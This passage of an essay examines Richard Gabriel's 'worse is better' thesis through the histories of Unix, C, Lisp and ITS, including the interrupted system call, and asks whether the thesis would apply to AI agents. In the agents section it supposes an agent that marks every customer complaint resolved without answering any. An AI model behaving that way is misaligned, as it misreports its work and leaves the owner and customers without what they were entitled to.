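# The "worse is better" thesis: why simple, flawed software wins markets, and whether AI agents would follow

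## Unix, Lisp and the origin of the phrase

"Worse is better" is the thesis, roughly, that a simple program that works well enough will spread further than a rival whose designers insisted on getting everything right. Richard P. Gabriel, an American computer scientist, put it forward in 1990. His examples of the simple kind were the operating system Unix and the programming language C. His example of the other kind was Lisp, a language that he had helped to standardise and that his own company was struggling to sell. He remained undecided about the thesis, and over the next ten years he published both attacks on it and defences of it.

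### Operating systems, languages and compilers

An operating system is the program that manages a computer for the other programs on it. It divides memory and processor time among them, keeps track of files, and handles keyboards, screens and disks, so a programmer writing a word processor doesn't need to know how each disk works. Windows and Android are examples.

People write programs in a programming language, a notation of words and symbols with strict rules. A processor runs only numerical instructions, which differ from one type of machine to another, so a program called a compiler translates the text into those instructions. Programmers can also write without a compiler, in assembly language, which spells out the machine's instructions nearly one for one. Such programs are compact and fast, but they run on only one type of machine.

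Porting a program means moving it to a different type of machine. *Portability of C Programs and the UNIX System* (Johnson and Ritchie, 1978) calls programs portable to the extent that moving them takes "much less effort than it would take to rewrite them". To port a program written in a language such as C, someone first writes or adapts a compiler that produces the new machine's instructions, then compiles the existing source code with it, and then fixes whatever depended on the old machine, such as the size of its memory words, its character set or the layout of its files. The paper argues for portability on economic grounds. A large organisation owns a variety of computers and wants the same program on many of them, and without portability it must pay to rewrite the program for each.

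### New Jersey and MIT

Gabriel's *The Rise of Worse is Better*, the excerpt that made the thesis famous, calls the careful style of design the MIT approach and the simple style the New Jersey approach, because Unix and C came from Bell Labs in Murray Hill, New Jersey. The history is more complicated than those labels suggest, since Unix and the best-known MIT operating system of the period both began among people who had turned away from the same project.

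That project was Multics, a time-sharing system, which lets many people at separate terminals use one computer at once. Bell Labs joined MIT and General Electric to build it in 1964 and pulled out in 1969. Ritchie (1980), in *The Evolution of the Unix Time-sharing System*, wrote that Bell Labs left because people there thought Multics had plainly failed to deliver any usable system promptly. Dennis Ritchie had worked on Multics and went on to help create Unix, so he was hardly a neutral witness. A former Multics engineer disputes the word "failed" on the history site Multicians. By his account, development continued for sixteen years after Bell Labs left, met almost all its stated goals and led to the sale of many large systems.

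Ken Thompson, Ritchie and a few colleagues began Unix in 1969 to replace the comfortable system they were about to lose. Their managers would not buy them a large machine, so Thompson used a neglected PDP-7, a small computer with about 18 kilobytes of memory, far less than one phone photograph takes up. Brian Kernighan, another Bell Labs programmer, suggested the name as a pun on Multics. Thompson wrote the first version in assembly language. Between 1971 and 1973, Ritchie developed C from Thompson's earlier language, B, and in the summer of 1973 the two men rewrote the core of Unix in C.

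The rewrite made porting Unix feasible, but nobody did it for several more years. Ritchie (1993) recalled in *The Development of the C Language* that the group cared little about portability at first, and that the real growth of Unix began only after they and their colleagues had moved it to other machines, first the Interdata 8/32 and then the much more popular VAX. He called C "quirky, flawed, and an enormous success".

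The MIT operating system in Gabriel's contrast was ITS, the Incompatible Timesharing System. Programmers at MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory wrote it in the late 1960s because they disliked the direction Multics had taken. They chose the name as a joke on an older MIT system, the Compatible Time-Sharing System. ITS ran on the PDP-10, a large and expensive computer.

Lisp was the language of that laboratory and of much artificial intelligence research elsewhere. By the early 1980s it had split into a number of dialects, none of them a standard. In 1981 a group made up largely of former MIT people began to merge several of these into Common Lisp. Gabriel was one of the group's five core members, and his company, Lucid, sold Lisp systems from 1984 to 1994. He therefore belonged to the side that he argued was losing to the New Jersey style.

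### A joke on a porch

Gabriel's website, Dreamsongs, has the fullest account of how the phrase arose. In 1989 the Lisp business was in trouble. Companies selling artificial intelligence had promised more than their products could do, and some of them had started to blame Lisp. That spring Gabriel was sitting on the porch at Lucid with some of the programmers when somebody asked him why people thought C and Unix were better than Lisp. He answered, as a joke, that worse is better. They laughed about it for a while as he tried to invent an argument for why something "clearly lousy" could be good.

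A few months later the organisers of EuroPAL, a small European conference on practical uses of Lisp, invited Gabriel to give the keynote, and he made the joke part of a serious talk. He delivered it at Cambridge University in March 1990 to an audience he estimates at 500 to 800. After a long silence, Gerald Sussman, the MIT computer scientist who had co-invented the Lisp dialect Scheme, "largely ridiculed" the talk, and Carl Hewitt, also of MIT, was just as harsh. Gabriel spent half an hour defending himself. The British computer press reported the event under headlines such as "Lisp Dead, Gabriel States", and one paper ran a photograph of Bruce Springsteen with the caption "New Jersey Style".

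Gabriel opened *Lisp: Good News, Bad News, How to Win Big* (1994) by saying that Lisp had done quite well over ten years. The headlines got the paper nearly backwards. Its list of Lisp's successes comes before the failures and includes three tests on which Lisp programs took between 0.90 and 1.07 times as long as the same programs in C. The "worse is better" thesis is one part of the discussion of what had gone wrong. Gabriel was writing for Lisp users and wanted them to change how they designed the language.

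Gabriel put the paper away and assumed that nothing would come of it. About a year later Lucid hired Jamie Zawinski, a programmer barely out of his teens, who got to know the company by reading Gabriel's unprotected computer files. Zawinski found the paper, cut out the sections on worse is better and sent them to friends at Carnegie Mellon University. They forwarded the text to friends at Bell Labs, and it spread widely from there. Soon Gabriel was receiving about ten requests a day for the full paper. Departments at several large companies, including, as he remembered, DEC, HP and IBM, asked permission to use it in planning their software for the 1990s. In June 1991 the magazine *AI Expert* republished the piece for American readers.

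Zawinski's excerpt left out most of the material on Lisp, so many people encountered the thesis as a general law of software, without the context of the dispute that produced it.

Nearly all of this history comes from Gabriel himself. A second account from the early 1990s agrees on the main events, but Gabriel wrote it too, under a pseudonym. He also dated the keynote inconsistently, to 1989 in a 1992 editorial and to March 1990 in both longer accounts, though the discrepancy doesn't affect the argument.

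### Gabriel against Gabriel

The second telling comes from the first published attack on the thesis, which Gabriel wrote himself under a pseudonym. He was writing so many magazine columns in the early 1990s that he signed some of them "Nickieben Bourbaki", after Nicolas Bourbaki, the shared pseudonym of a group of French mathematicians. He meant his staff to use the name too, but none of them did. In *Worse is Better is Worse*, from the winter of 1991–92, Bourbaki posed as an old friend correcting Gabriel for his own good. He denied that the two styles had ever really competed, and he called the advice to aim low at first "corrosive" for young programmers.

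Gabriel replied under his own name in the autumn of 1992 with *Is Worse Really Better?*, published in the *Journal of Object-Oriented Programming*. He had been showing colleagues at Lucid drafts arguing both sides, and one of them seriously feared for his sanity. In the article he restated the case for "worse is better" and added some arguments, but claimed only "a real chance" that some form of it was valid. He then applied the thesis to C++, an extension of C, and concluded that C++ would probably beat better-designed languages, a prospect he found "chilling".

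In the middle of the decade he worked as a management consultant and read economics and biology to find out why "worse is better" might work. That reading led to a keynote talk on how software wins and a chapter in his book *Patterns of Software*.

Gabriel remained undecided about the thesis. In 2000 Martine Devos asked him for a position paper for a panel she was organising on it at OOPSLA, a conference on object-oriented programming. His first paper, *Back to the Future: Is Worse (Still) Better?* (Gabriel), argued against worse is better. About a month later, *Back to the Future: Worse (Still) is Better!* (Gabriel, 2000) argued for it. Devos combined the two into a single statement, which the conference printed as *Back to the future* (Gabriel, 2000). During the session, the participants kept changing sides of the table. Gabriel watched from the audience because he had lost his voice that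 morning while giving a talk that listed rejecting worse is better among the conditions for excellence.

These papers disagree less than their titles suggest. In the 2000 paper against the thesis, Gabriel treats the success of inferior products as a familiar and depressing fact, and complains that whatever pleases a great many people must appeal to the little they have in common. In the paper in favour, he writes mostly about craft, arguing that good software grows slowly, through small repairs, in languages that give the programmer control over detail. Only Bourbaki disputes that inferior products win. For most of the decade, then, Gabriel seems to have been torn less over whether simple, flawed systems spread than over whether anyone should welcome this or set out to build them.

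In a retrospective on his website, Dreamsongs, Gabriel writes that he "still can't decide" whether worse is better, and he leaves the question to his readers. The page ends with a remark by the computer scientist Jim Waldo that the essay is "either misunderstood or wrong".

### From programs to AI agents

Gabriel's essay already discussed artificial intelligence, which in 1990 chiefly meant programs that applied rules collected from human experts. He warned readers not to conclude that C was the right language for such software. An early half-solution has to be "basically right", he wrote, and for that purpose C was not. He was writing about the language for building AI programs, but the same reasoning can apply to AI systems as products that companies release earlier or later, in better or worse condition, and that customers choose among.

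The products in question are AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps by taking actions, such as running code or sending messages. If someone asks for a weekend in Lisbon for under 400 euros, a chatbot replies with suggestions, while an agent searches for flights, compares hotels, fills in the booking forms and pays.

An agent is imperfectly aligned if it sometimes pursues something other than what its developer and its user intend. Suppose a shop owner tells an agent to deal with a backlog of customer complaints, and the agent marks them all as resolved without answering any. It has cleared the list, but the owner wanted the customers answered. An agent that answers every complaint but gets a delivery date wrong has a different fault. It was working on the right task and made a mistake, much like an ordinary program with a bug.

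Gabriel's essay raises two questions. The first is whether the thesis is true of software, which depends on whether Unix and C were worse than their rivals, whether they spread because they were simple, and whether anyone later added what the first versions left out. The second is whether the thesis also applies to AI agents, so that companies releasing imperfectly aligned agents early would displace more careful companies.

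Knowing whether the thesis is right about Unix would not settle whether it is right about agents. Unix may have spread for reasons that do not apply to the market for agents, such as the low price of the computers it ran on. The thesis could also be wrong about Unix and right about agents, if being first to market matters more now than it did in the 1970s.

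## What the thesis says, and how a simple design is supposed to spread

Gabriel described the worse-is-better philosophy as "only slightly different" from the other style of design, which he called "the right thing". Designers of both kinds want a system to be simple, correct, consistent and complete. They differ in what they give up when they can't have all four.

### The two rankings

Simplicity can refer to the implementation, meaning how easy a system is to build and to move to other machines, or to the interface, meaning how easy it is to use correctly. The two can conflict. An automatic gearbox, for example, is easier to drive than a manual one but harder to build. A system is correct if everything a user can observe it doing is what it ought to do. A consistent design handles similar things in similar ways, so someone who has learnt one part can guess how others work. A complete design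 covers the situations its users can reasonably expect to meet.

The table follows Gabriel's wording of 1990, slightly shortened.

| Quality | The right thing | Worse is better |
|---|---|---|
| Simplicity | Implementation and interface must both be simple, but the interface matters more | Implementation and interface must both be simple, but the implementation matters more, and simplicity outranks everything else |
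| Correctness | The design must be correct in all observable aspects, without exception | The design must be correct in all observable aspects, but it is "slightly better to be simple than correct" |
| Consistency | As important as correctness, and worth a little simplicity and completeness | The design must not be too inconsistent, but consistency can give way to simplicity; dropping rare cases is better still |
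| Completeness | The design must cover all reasonably expected cases, and simplicity must not cut into this too far | The design should cover all reasonably expected cases, but completeness can give way to any other quality and must give way to a simple implementation |

The MIT approach puts correctness and consistency first and ease of implementation last. The New Jersey approach puts ease of implementation first, with correctness close behind. Gabriel didn't make clear how it ranks consistency and completeness. He said designers could sacrifice completeness for any other quality, but also that they could sacrifice consistency for completeness as long as the system stayed simple.

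Gabriel admitted that he had caricatured the New Jersey style to make it look bad. He claimed that even the caricature has better survival characteristics, the properties that make a design spread and last whether or not experts judge it good. Bourbaki replied that nobody had ever followed such a philosophy, and that the real alternative to the right thing was no design at all. Bourbaki also doubted that anyone had ever built a pure example of the right thing, since every project makes compromises under outside limits such as the size of the machine. This is a fair objection to the labels but a weaker one to the rankings, because designers who value all four qualities still have to choose when two conflict. Gabriel had an example of two groups choosing differently.

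### The interrupted system call

The example comes from a conversation between a man from MIT, who knew the operating system ITS, and a man from Berkeley who worked on Unix. The MIT man had been reading the Unix source code and couldn't find the part that dealt with a particular problem.

The problem concerns system calls. A program makes one when it needs to use a disk, a keyboard or a printer, and the operating system takes control until the job is done. The call is usually a single instruction in the program, however long the job takes. The processor keeps its place in a program with the program counter, which stores the address of the next instruction.

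Suppose a program makes a system call to print 1,000 characters on a slow terminal, and the user presses the interrupt key after 400 of them. The operating system has to stop the program, run a short routine that the program's author wrote for interrupts, and then let the program continue. If the program had been doing ordinary arithmetic, the system could save the program counter and a few other values, and later resume exactly where it left off. But during a system call, the program counter can only point to the call or to the instruction after it. Only the operating system's working memory holds the record that 400 characters have been printed, along with any resources reserved for the job. The program would therefore print the first 400 characters twice if it resumed at the call, or lose the last 600 if it resumed after it.

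ITS made sure that nobody ever saw a half-finished call. Bawden's *PCLSRing* describes the technique in full. Its name plays on "program counter" and "loser", the MIT programmers' affectionate word for a user. If an interrupted call can finish quickly, ITS lets it finish. Otherwise ITS backs out of it. The printing call starts with two values in the program's memory, the address of the first character and the number of characters to print. ITS updates both as it prints, so that after 400 characters they give the address of the 401st and a count of 600. When the interrupt arrives, ITS works through a list of clean-up actions, such as releasing any resource that the call had locked, and sets the program counter back to the call itself. After the interrupt routine runs, the program makes the call again with the new values and prints the remaining 600 characters. The program's author didn't have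 to write any code for this.

ITS's programmers had to write a lot of code, because at every point where a system call might have to wait, they had to allow for it never getting any further. A disk, for example, might deliver data after the program that requested it had left the call. ITS then had to keep the data in case the program came back, and eventually reclaim the space if it didn't. Bawden thought the principle was easy for users to understand but "tricky to implement". Gabriel gave two figures for the length of the code, and both look like guesses. He put it at about 60 pages of assembly language in *Money Through Innovation Reconsidered*, a chapter he was writing as Windows 95 came out, and at about a hundred when he wrote as Bourbaki.

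Interruptions of this kind were common. Bawden took measurements on a small MIT machine in the winter of 1988–89, when it usually had three or four people logged in. Over ten days, ITS ran the procedure about three times a second. In 60.3 per cent of cases, it found the program waiting inside a system call and had to back it out. In another 3.8 per cent, ITS had to wait for a program that was busy inside a call, usually for a few hundredths of a second or less. Bawden hoped younger systems would adopt the technique. He believed no other operating system had used it, but the Computer History Wiki's *PCLSRing* entry lists two more with some form of it.

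Unix simply abandons the call. According to the *signal(2)* page of the UNIX Programmer's Manual, in the edition known as 7th Edition Unix, a call that reads from or writes to a slow device ends early when the program handles an interrupt, and it returns an error. The program "may then, if it wishes, re-execute the call". In C, a programmer who wants to read from the terminal safely writes something like this:

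```c
do {
    n = read(terminal, buffer, size);
} while (n == -1 && errno == EINTR);
```

Here `read` fetches some characters and returns the number it fetched, or −1 if it failed. The system stores the reason for a failure in `errno`, and `EINTR` is the code for an interruption. The loop repeats the call as long as it fails with `EINTR`. If some of the data has already been transferred when the interruption comes, a modern system returns the number of characters transferred, as the GNU C Library's *Primitives Interrupted by Signals* explains. In the printing example, the programmer would then have to advance the address by 400 and reduce the count to 600, which ITS did automatically.

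The Unix man defended this as the right choice, because the ITS solution was too complex and programmers could easily add the loop. The MIT man answered that the implementation was simple but the interface was complex. Both were correct, because Unix had moved the work from the people who built the system to the people who wrote programs for it. Some of them didn't do it, and the GNU manual describes forgetting the check as "a common source of error". Bourbaki reminded his readers that this was why they had seen Unix programs crash after being interrupted from the keyboard and resumed.

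At roughly fifty lines to a page, 60 pages is 3,000 lines, or about a thousand loops like the one above. Once programmers had written more than a thousand of these loops, Unix had required more typing overall than ITS. But Unix's builders saved the 60 pages at the beginning, when the system's size determined how soon they could release it and how easily they could move it to another machine.

Gabriel wrote that Unix programmers had to check for errors after each system call, but according to the manual, the problem arises only in certain calls, chiefly those that wait for a slow device or another event. Simplicity was also not the only reason for the Unix behaviour, according to an old Unix programming guide that survives as FreeBSD's *Signals*. If a program went back to reading the terminal after an interrupt, nothing would seem to happen until the user typed another line, so the designers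 ended the read to make the interrupt take effect at once. Bourbaki added that the long ITS solution was likely to contain mistakes, and asked whether faulty code for backing out of calls was any better than leaving the problem to programmers. Berkeley's version of Unix later restarted interrupted calls by default, according to BSD's *siginterrupt* manual page.

### How the simple system gets everywhere

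Gabriel's mechanism begins with porting. C requires programmers to write in a form that a compiler can translate easily, so a decent C compiler is not hard to write. Early Unix was small and simple in structure. When a new type of computer appeared, someone could have C and then Unix running on it fairly soon. ITS could not be ported so readily, because its programmers had written it in PDP-10 assembly language to make it fast enough. The code for backing out of system calls helped tie it to that machine.

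A simple design can also spread because it runs on the hardware people actually own. Gabriel pointed out that half of all computers are smaller or slower than the median one, which is true by definition but easily forgotten by designers who work on the best machines. Unix and C needed few resources, so they ran well on the poorer half, where a system that needed the best hardware could not run. In *Money Through Innovation Reconsidered*, he estimated that mainstream users were always running equipment at least two generations old.

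Gabriel estimated that Unix and C gave people between 50 and 80 per cent of what they wanted from an operating system and a programming language. His argument depends on whether that share is enough, not on the exact figures, which he didn't explain. If it is enough, someone with a modest computer will choose a system that does half the job and runs on their machine over one that does the whole job but needs a computer they can't afford.

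The system now spreads from machine to machine, and Gabriel called Unix and C "the ultimate computer viruses". Programs written in C for Unix can move to any machine that Unix has reached, so each new port brings existing programs with it. In Gabriel's restatement of 1992 the argument is an evolutionary one, in which a system that occupies a large territory and shapes it before its rivals arrive has an advantage over them. (Economists would look for network effects and lock-in here.)

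Gabriel later loosened the comparison with a virus. *Models of Software Acceptance*, the slides for his keynote on how software wins, puts Unix under a "Virus/Symbiont Model", in which a product attaches itself to something that is already growing. Unix attached itself to the PDP-11 and the VAX, C to Unix, and Microsoft's DOS to the IBM PC. This is a weaker claim for simplicity, because a product that spreads this way owes much of its success to what it is attached to rather than to its own properties.

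By this stage programmers have learnt to give up some safety and convenience for speed, and users have learnt to expect less than the right thing. Their large numbers also create pressure to improve the system, perhaps to 90 per cent of what people want. As evidence, Gabriel wrote that Lisp compilers in 1987 were about as good as C compilers, but many more experts wanted to improve the C ones. He forecast that by 1995 the world would have a good operating system and a good programming language, and that "the bad news is that they will be Unix and C++".

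These last two steps seem to conflict, since users who expect less will presumably demand less. Gabriel put both in the same sentence without reconciling them, and he probably needs both. Users with higher expectations could switch to a more complete rival while the simple system was still half-finished, but the system would stay half-finished if users stopped asking for anything better.

Only the first two steps, the porting and the modest hardware, depend on a simple implementation. The later steps would help any product that had become common. Gabriel mentioned one more benefit of the simple style itself. New Jersey tools are too weak for building one enormous program, so people have to assemble large systems from reusable parts, and they get into the habit of making programs that work together.

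### How the right thing loses

Gabriel described two ways the right thing could fail. In the "big complex system" scenario, the designers want nearly everything and don't worry about how hard it will be to build. The product takes years, needs complicated tools, and runs satisfactorily only on the most advanced hardware. Gabriel assigned 80 per cent of the effort to the last 20 per cent of the functions. At a steady pace, a team on a five-year project would finish four-fifths of the functions in the first year and spend the other four years on the rest, while a rival that had stopped at four-fifths was already gaining users. His example was Common Lisp, and he thought classic AI software had followed the same scenario.

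The "diamond-like jewel" is small, but its designers take a very long time over it because they want every part to be right. Almost nobody can then make it run fast. Gabriel's example was the Lisp dialect Scheme.

He thought the big complex system didn't have to be so big. Designers who want the right thing often plan it as a single piece, but nothing in the philosophy requires them to. He recommended that the Lisp community instead release half of the right thing first, then bring it up to 90 per cent once people depend on it.

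*Money Through Innovation Reconsidered* adds a commercial reason for the failure. A company that puts all its money into a complete product finds out only at the end whether customers want it, and if they don't, the product is too big to change quickly. Gabriel was partly describing his own company, Lucid. To use Lisp as Lucid sold it, a customer had to believe in artificial intelligence, learn an unusual language, adopt unfamiliar programming tools, and accept a limited connection to all other software. Most customers stood to gain something more modest, which he thought Lucid could have offered in a more familiar environment. He allowed that a late and excellent product might still sweep the market, but called this "simply unlikely."

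### The list five years later

The same chapter contains a second version of the worse-is-better list. Gabriel introduced it as the theory he had proposed in 1990, but he had changed it. The design must still be simple to implement, and designers must still drop functions that would complicate the implementation. The new version omits the clause that made it slightly better to be simple than correct, and requires the design to be correct in all observable aspects. Consistency is less of a concern because designers choose the smallest possible scope for the first release, which leaves less to keep consistent.

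Gabriel then says that the finished program should be fast and small, should work with the tools people already use, and "should be bug-free, and if that requires implementing fewer features, do it". He would rather have a "rock solid" product with too few features than one that met an expert's full requirements.

This is a more attractive thesis, and Unix fits it less well. Gabriel used the interrupted system call again in the same chapter as an example of poor engineering, and conceded that it had caused many Unix programs to crash. A defender of Unix could blame the programs, since the call behaves exactly as the manual describes, but the distinction makes little difference to a user who has lost work.

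Gabriel's keynote slides keep the sentence about being correct in all observable aspects but put it under the heading "Minimal Correctness". He also used the list to assess particular languages. C++ passes on minimal correctness and Java fails because it is "too elegant", so he seems to have meant that designers shouldn't aim for more correctness than the job needs. From this checklist, he concluded that C++ might never get beyond a niche and that Java's owners were turning a certain success into a loss, but both became two of the most widely used languages in the world.

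### Missing functions and wrong functions

In his first list, Gabriel tolerated both missing functions and functions that work incorrectly. By the second, he had stopped tolerating the incorrect ones. Someone writing a book will notice on the first day if a word processor has no footnotes, and will use another program. If it prints some footnotes on the wrong page, the writer may not notice until the book is in the shops.

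Under the 1990 rankings, designers may give up completeness freely but correctness only slightly, and they should drop rare cases before making the design inconsistent. The later list allows only missing functions. Gabriel already showed this preference in 1990 in his plan for a new Lisp, where he recommended leaving a capability out of the core language if it could not be simple both to build and to use.

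Unix had examples of both. As the manual describes it, the interrupted call is a missing function, because Unix reports the interruption but doesn't resume the call. A programmer can supply what's missing with a three-line loop. In an old online discussion preserved as *Not a typewriter*, a programmer described a worse problem. Some calls could finish their work and still report that an interrupt had stopped them, which he called the "maybe I did it and maybe I didn't" side of system calls. In that case, the usual loop repeats work that has already been done.

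The two defects also differ in how easily a developer can fix them later. Adding footnotes to a word processor leaves existing documents unchanged, but changing what a function does can break every program that works around the old behaviour. Releasing early and improving later is therefore much safer when the early version does too little than when it does the wrong thing.

Gabriel's condition was that the first version must be "basically good", or "basically right", before its portability will make it spread. C failed this test as a language for AI software, although in the same essay Gabriel praised its survival characteristics as the language of Unix. Whether a product is basically right therefore depends on how well it fits a particular job, not on its popularity elsewhere.

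He never defined the phrase. He probably meant that people should be able to extend the half already built into the whole. Additions can supply missing parts, but they can't correct a wrong starting point. His later wordings support this reading. He wrote in *Money Through Innovation Reconsidered* that a successful system starts with "a kernel of good technology", and in 2000 he described a first release that is "not so good but on the right track".

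A designer can't use any of these phrases to recognise such a start in advance, which is a serious weakness. A supporter can say that a simple product was basically right if it spreads and that it wasn't if it fails, so the thesis can fit any outcome. It can only be tested if someone judges whether a product is basically right before seeing how it sells, as Gabriel did with C and AI software. Even so, the condition rules out the crude version of the thesis, in which any shoddy product wins if it is cheap and early. The remaining claim is that, among designs that are already sound at the core, the simplest to build will spread furthest.

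### Two ideas that resemble it

Gabriel's shortest definition of worse is better, on Dreamsongs, is that it is better "to start with a minimal creation and grow it as needed". This resembles the minimum viable product, which the entrepreneur Eric Ries popularised around 2010, but the two have different purposes. A minimum viable product is an experiment, the least a company can put in front of customers to find out whether they want it. It succeeds if the company learns something, even if the company then throws it away. Its inner workings hardly matter, and staff can do by hand what customers suppose a computer is doing. In Gabriel's thesis, the first version lasts, and it spreads because its inner workings are simple. Gabriel also put less emphasis on speed. His keynote slides list "first-to-market wins" among the common misconceptions of business, and he wrote in his 2000 paper in favour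 of worse is better that "there is merit in going slowly".

Disruptive innovation is closer to Gabriel's thesis. The business scholar Clayton Christensen developed the idea in the 1990s to explain why well-run companies lose to weaker products. A newcomer sells something cheaper and less capable to customers whom the established companies neglect. The established companies see no reason to respond because their best customers don't want the product, and by the time it is good enough for the main market, it is too late. Gabriel told a similar story about Japanese carmakers, who entered the United States with cheap cars of moderate quality and later moved up to luxury models. But Christensen's theory is about how established companies choose which customers to serve, so it requires an established company to disrupt, and the disruptive product may be very hard to make. Gabriel's is about how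 engineers design, and it would apply even in a new market with no established companies. In Christensen's account, the cheap product improves until it meets the main market's existing standards, while in Gabriel's, users lower their standards before most of the improvement arrives.

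## Whether Unix and C were worse than their rivals

Gabriel assumed in 1990 that Unix and C were worse than the systems they beat, and many of his readers agreed. If Unix and C were better, their success needs no special explanation.

### What Unix competed with

Bourbaki denied that there had ever been a contest. Some of his nine rebuttals are jokes, but his argument about hardware is serious. Early Unix ran on the PDP-11, a small computer from the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). The operating systems Gabriel admired, such as ITS, ran on DEC's PDP-10, which had a different kind of customer. A laboratory that owned a PDP-11 couldn't run ITS on it, so it never had to choose between ITS and Unix. Bourbaki named DEC's RT-11 as the main alternative on the PDP-11, thought it "vastly worse than Unix", and concluded that Unix was the right thing for that machine.

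He also thought that Unix and C spread because of the machines they ran on, as Gabriel's keynote slides would later suggest. A small research grant would pay for a PDP-11. Its successor, the VAX, cost more, but still only a fifth as much as a PDP-10, whose memory limit DEC never really fixed. By his account, C had no rival on either the PDP-11 or the VAX, and it wasn't obviously a worse language. It had the usual data types, modern control structures and a respectable ancestry going back to Algol 60. So, in his view, nobody could point to a real case in which a worse design had beaten the right thing.

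Bourbaki was wrong that Unix had no serious rival on its own machines. The programmer Clement Cole, in *Unix*, a memoir of the period, lists four operating systems that DEC released for the PDP-11, and DEC later sold another, VMS, for the VAX. DEC earned money from this software, so it discouraged its customers from using Unix and didn't want to support those who did. Many used Unix anyway. Cheap hardware can't explain that choice, because the hardware was the same either way. They seem to have thought Unix was better. *Two Bits* (Kelty 2008), a history of free software, describes the systems that manufacturers supplied as "complex, poorly documented, buggy". Unix's success against these rivals supports Bourbaki's view that it was the right thing for those machines.

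Lisp and Unix competed directly in the market for workstations, which are powerful computers for one person. Yossi Kreinin's *What "Worse is Better vs The Right Thing" is really about* (2012) recounts how cheap Unix machines quickly replaced workstations built specially for Lisp. But the two kinds of machine differed so much in price that the outcome doesn't show which software people preferred.

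The cheap machines also fit Gabriel's explanation better than Bourbaki supposed. The PDP-11's low price helped Unix because Thompson and Ritchie had kept the system small enough to run on it. According to Cole, in 1977 a PDP-11/34 with its maximum 256 kilobytes of memory was barely enough for Unix. A machine of that class cost between $50,000 and $150,000 with disks and tapes, while large systems for science or accounting usually started at $500,000. Cole doubts that Unix would have succeeded if it had needed much larger equipment.

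### Better by whose measure

Jim Waldo, whose remark about the essay closes Gabriel's retrospective, argued in 2003 that the winner in each of the famous cases was better on the measures buyers used. C produced faster programs than Lisp, was easier to learn and easier for a team to use, and ran well on cheap computers. Gabriel had judged the two languages by other qualities.

Waldo gave the same answer about videotape. VHS cassettes could hold longer recordings than Sony's Betamax, VHS machines cost less, and buyers could choose among several manufacturers, so someone who wanted to record a whole film cheaply was right to buy VHS. People often call its success a victory for the worse product because Betamax had the better picture. Waldo concluded that "better" depends on the measure, and that engineers shouldn't assume their customers share theirs. He worried that the slogan "worse is better"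 had become an excuse for shoddy work.

Some of this is open to dispute. In tests Gabriel reported in 1990, Lisp programs ran about as fast as C programs. Gabriel also did account for cheap hardware, which is the second step in his explanation of how Unix spread. The two men largely agree about why C won but disagree about whether to call it worse.

Gabriel had made much the same point eleven years before Waldo, in his 1992 reply to Bourbaki. One of his arguments for worse is better was that supporters of the right thing "have chosen incorrect metrics to judge their systems", which weren't superior at all by better measures. Another was that programmers of modest talent write faster programs in a language like C, because they can see roughly how much work each line gives the machine. In 2000, arguing for the thesis again, Gabriel dismissed Lisp and Smalltalk, another language that experts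 admired, as "just someone's idea of elegance and prettiness". He wrote that a program's size and speed affect how pleasant it is to use, so they are part of its quality. On this view, anyone who calls a successful product inferior is leaving out something its users cared about.

Defining quality to include everything buyers care about defends Unix but makes the thesis trivial. Under that definition, the winner can never be worse than the loser, and "worse is better" means only that people buy what they prefer, which no sales figures could contradict.

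### A version that could be false

As with the phrase "basically right", the measures need to be settled before anyone looks at the sales. Suppose someone scored pairs of rival programs on Gabriel's four qualities without knowing which had sold better. They could roughly estimate implementation simplicity from the months a team needed to move each program to a new machine, and correctness from the number of ordinary cases it mishandled. Both programs in a pair would have to work well enough for the job, cost about the same and run on the same computers. Gabriel's thesis predicts that the easier one to build will gain more users, even when its rival is more correct and complete.

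That could be false in two ways. When neither program has an advantage in price or hardware, the more complete one might usually win, or the simpler one might win no more often than chance would predict, which would mean that something other than simplicity decides the outcome. Economists have tested a related question by comparing reviewers' ratings of software with market shares. The history of Unix can't provide such a test because it is a single case in which simplicity, price, hardware and licence all favoured Unix, but it can at least show which of them contributed to its success.

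### Winners that were not simple

Simplicity may be the wrong quality to test. Kreinin kept Gabriel's two names but thought Gabriel had defined them wrongly. His main example is x86, the processor family that Intel developed and most personal computers came to use. Engineers criticised x86 as too complicated. Its rivals included RISC processors, which have fewer and simpler instructions, and VLIW processors, which leave much of the instruction scheduling to the compiler. Both were easier to turn into fast chips. By Gabriel's ranking they had the simpler implementation, but x86 still beat them in the personal computer market.

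Kreinin quotes Bob Colwell, an engineer who left a failing VLIW company to design x86 chips at Intel. Some of Colwell's friends thought he was being irrational. He agreed that simpler is better when all else is equal, but argued that it wasn't equal here, because millions of people owned programs that ran only on x86 and would buy a new chip to run them faster. Sales on that scale would pay for the extra engineering and the larger chip. This strategy worked in the 1990s, when a larger, hotter chip was no great problem in a desktop machine. The RISC processor ARM won in phones, which are much harder to cool.

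His other example is the Netscape web browser. Jamie Zawinski, who had put Gabriel's excerpt into circulation, went from Lucid to the company that became Netscape. The programmers there believed a competitor would beat them if they took more than six months, so they removed features and shipped on time. Zawinski said much of the code wasn't very good because they wrote it so fast. Hurried code is often more tangled than careful code, so this was hardly a victory for simplicity either.

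Kreinin concluded that the common factor is economic pressure, which favoured simplicity for Unix, compatibility for x86 and speed of development for Netscape. A product is "worse" in the relevant sense when a technically better one exists but isn't economically viable.

The x86 case refutes the idea that only simple designs can win in this way. It is weaker evidence against the idea that simplicity helps a new system spread, because x86 was not new. It won because people already owned programs that ran on it, an advantage Gabriel also expected a successful system to gain. Netscape fits Gabriel's scheme better than Kreinin allows, because cutting features to finish a product sacrifices completeness, the quality Gabriel thought most expendable.

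Kreinin's version is also harder to test, because economic pressure can favour any quality. His version can therefore explain every winner after the event, but it predicts nothing until someone specifies the pressure in advance. The choice between the two versions still matters for AI agents, which are not simple to build. If Unix spread because it was simple, its success has little bearing on agents, but if deadlines and existing customers can have the same effect as simplicity, a flawed agent could spread however complicated it was.

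### Nearly free, with the source code

Unix may also have spread because of its terms of sale. In the 2000 panel statement, Gabriel suggested that cheaper and less effective technologies might eventually push out overpriced and over-engineered ones. Unix was very cheap for universities because of a lawsuit unrelated to its design.

Bell Labs belonged to AT&T, which had a legal monopoly over most American telephone service. The Justice Department sued AT&T in 1949, and the company settled in 1956 by accepting a consent decree, an agreement that a court enforces. *Dueling UNIXes and the UNIX Wars* (Salus, 2015) quotes the decree, which barred AT&T from starting to make equipment for sale or lease unless it was for telephony or telegraphy, with an exception for some experimental work. AT&T also had to license its patents to anyone who wanted them. Cole, an engineer who calls his description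 non-legal, understands the decree to mean that AT&T could not go into the computer business but had to make Unix available to people who asked.

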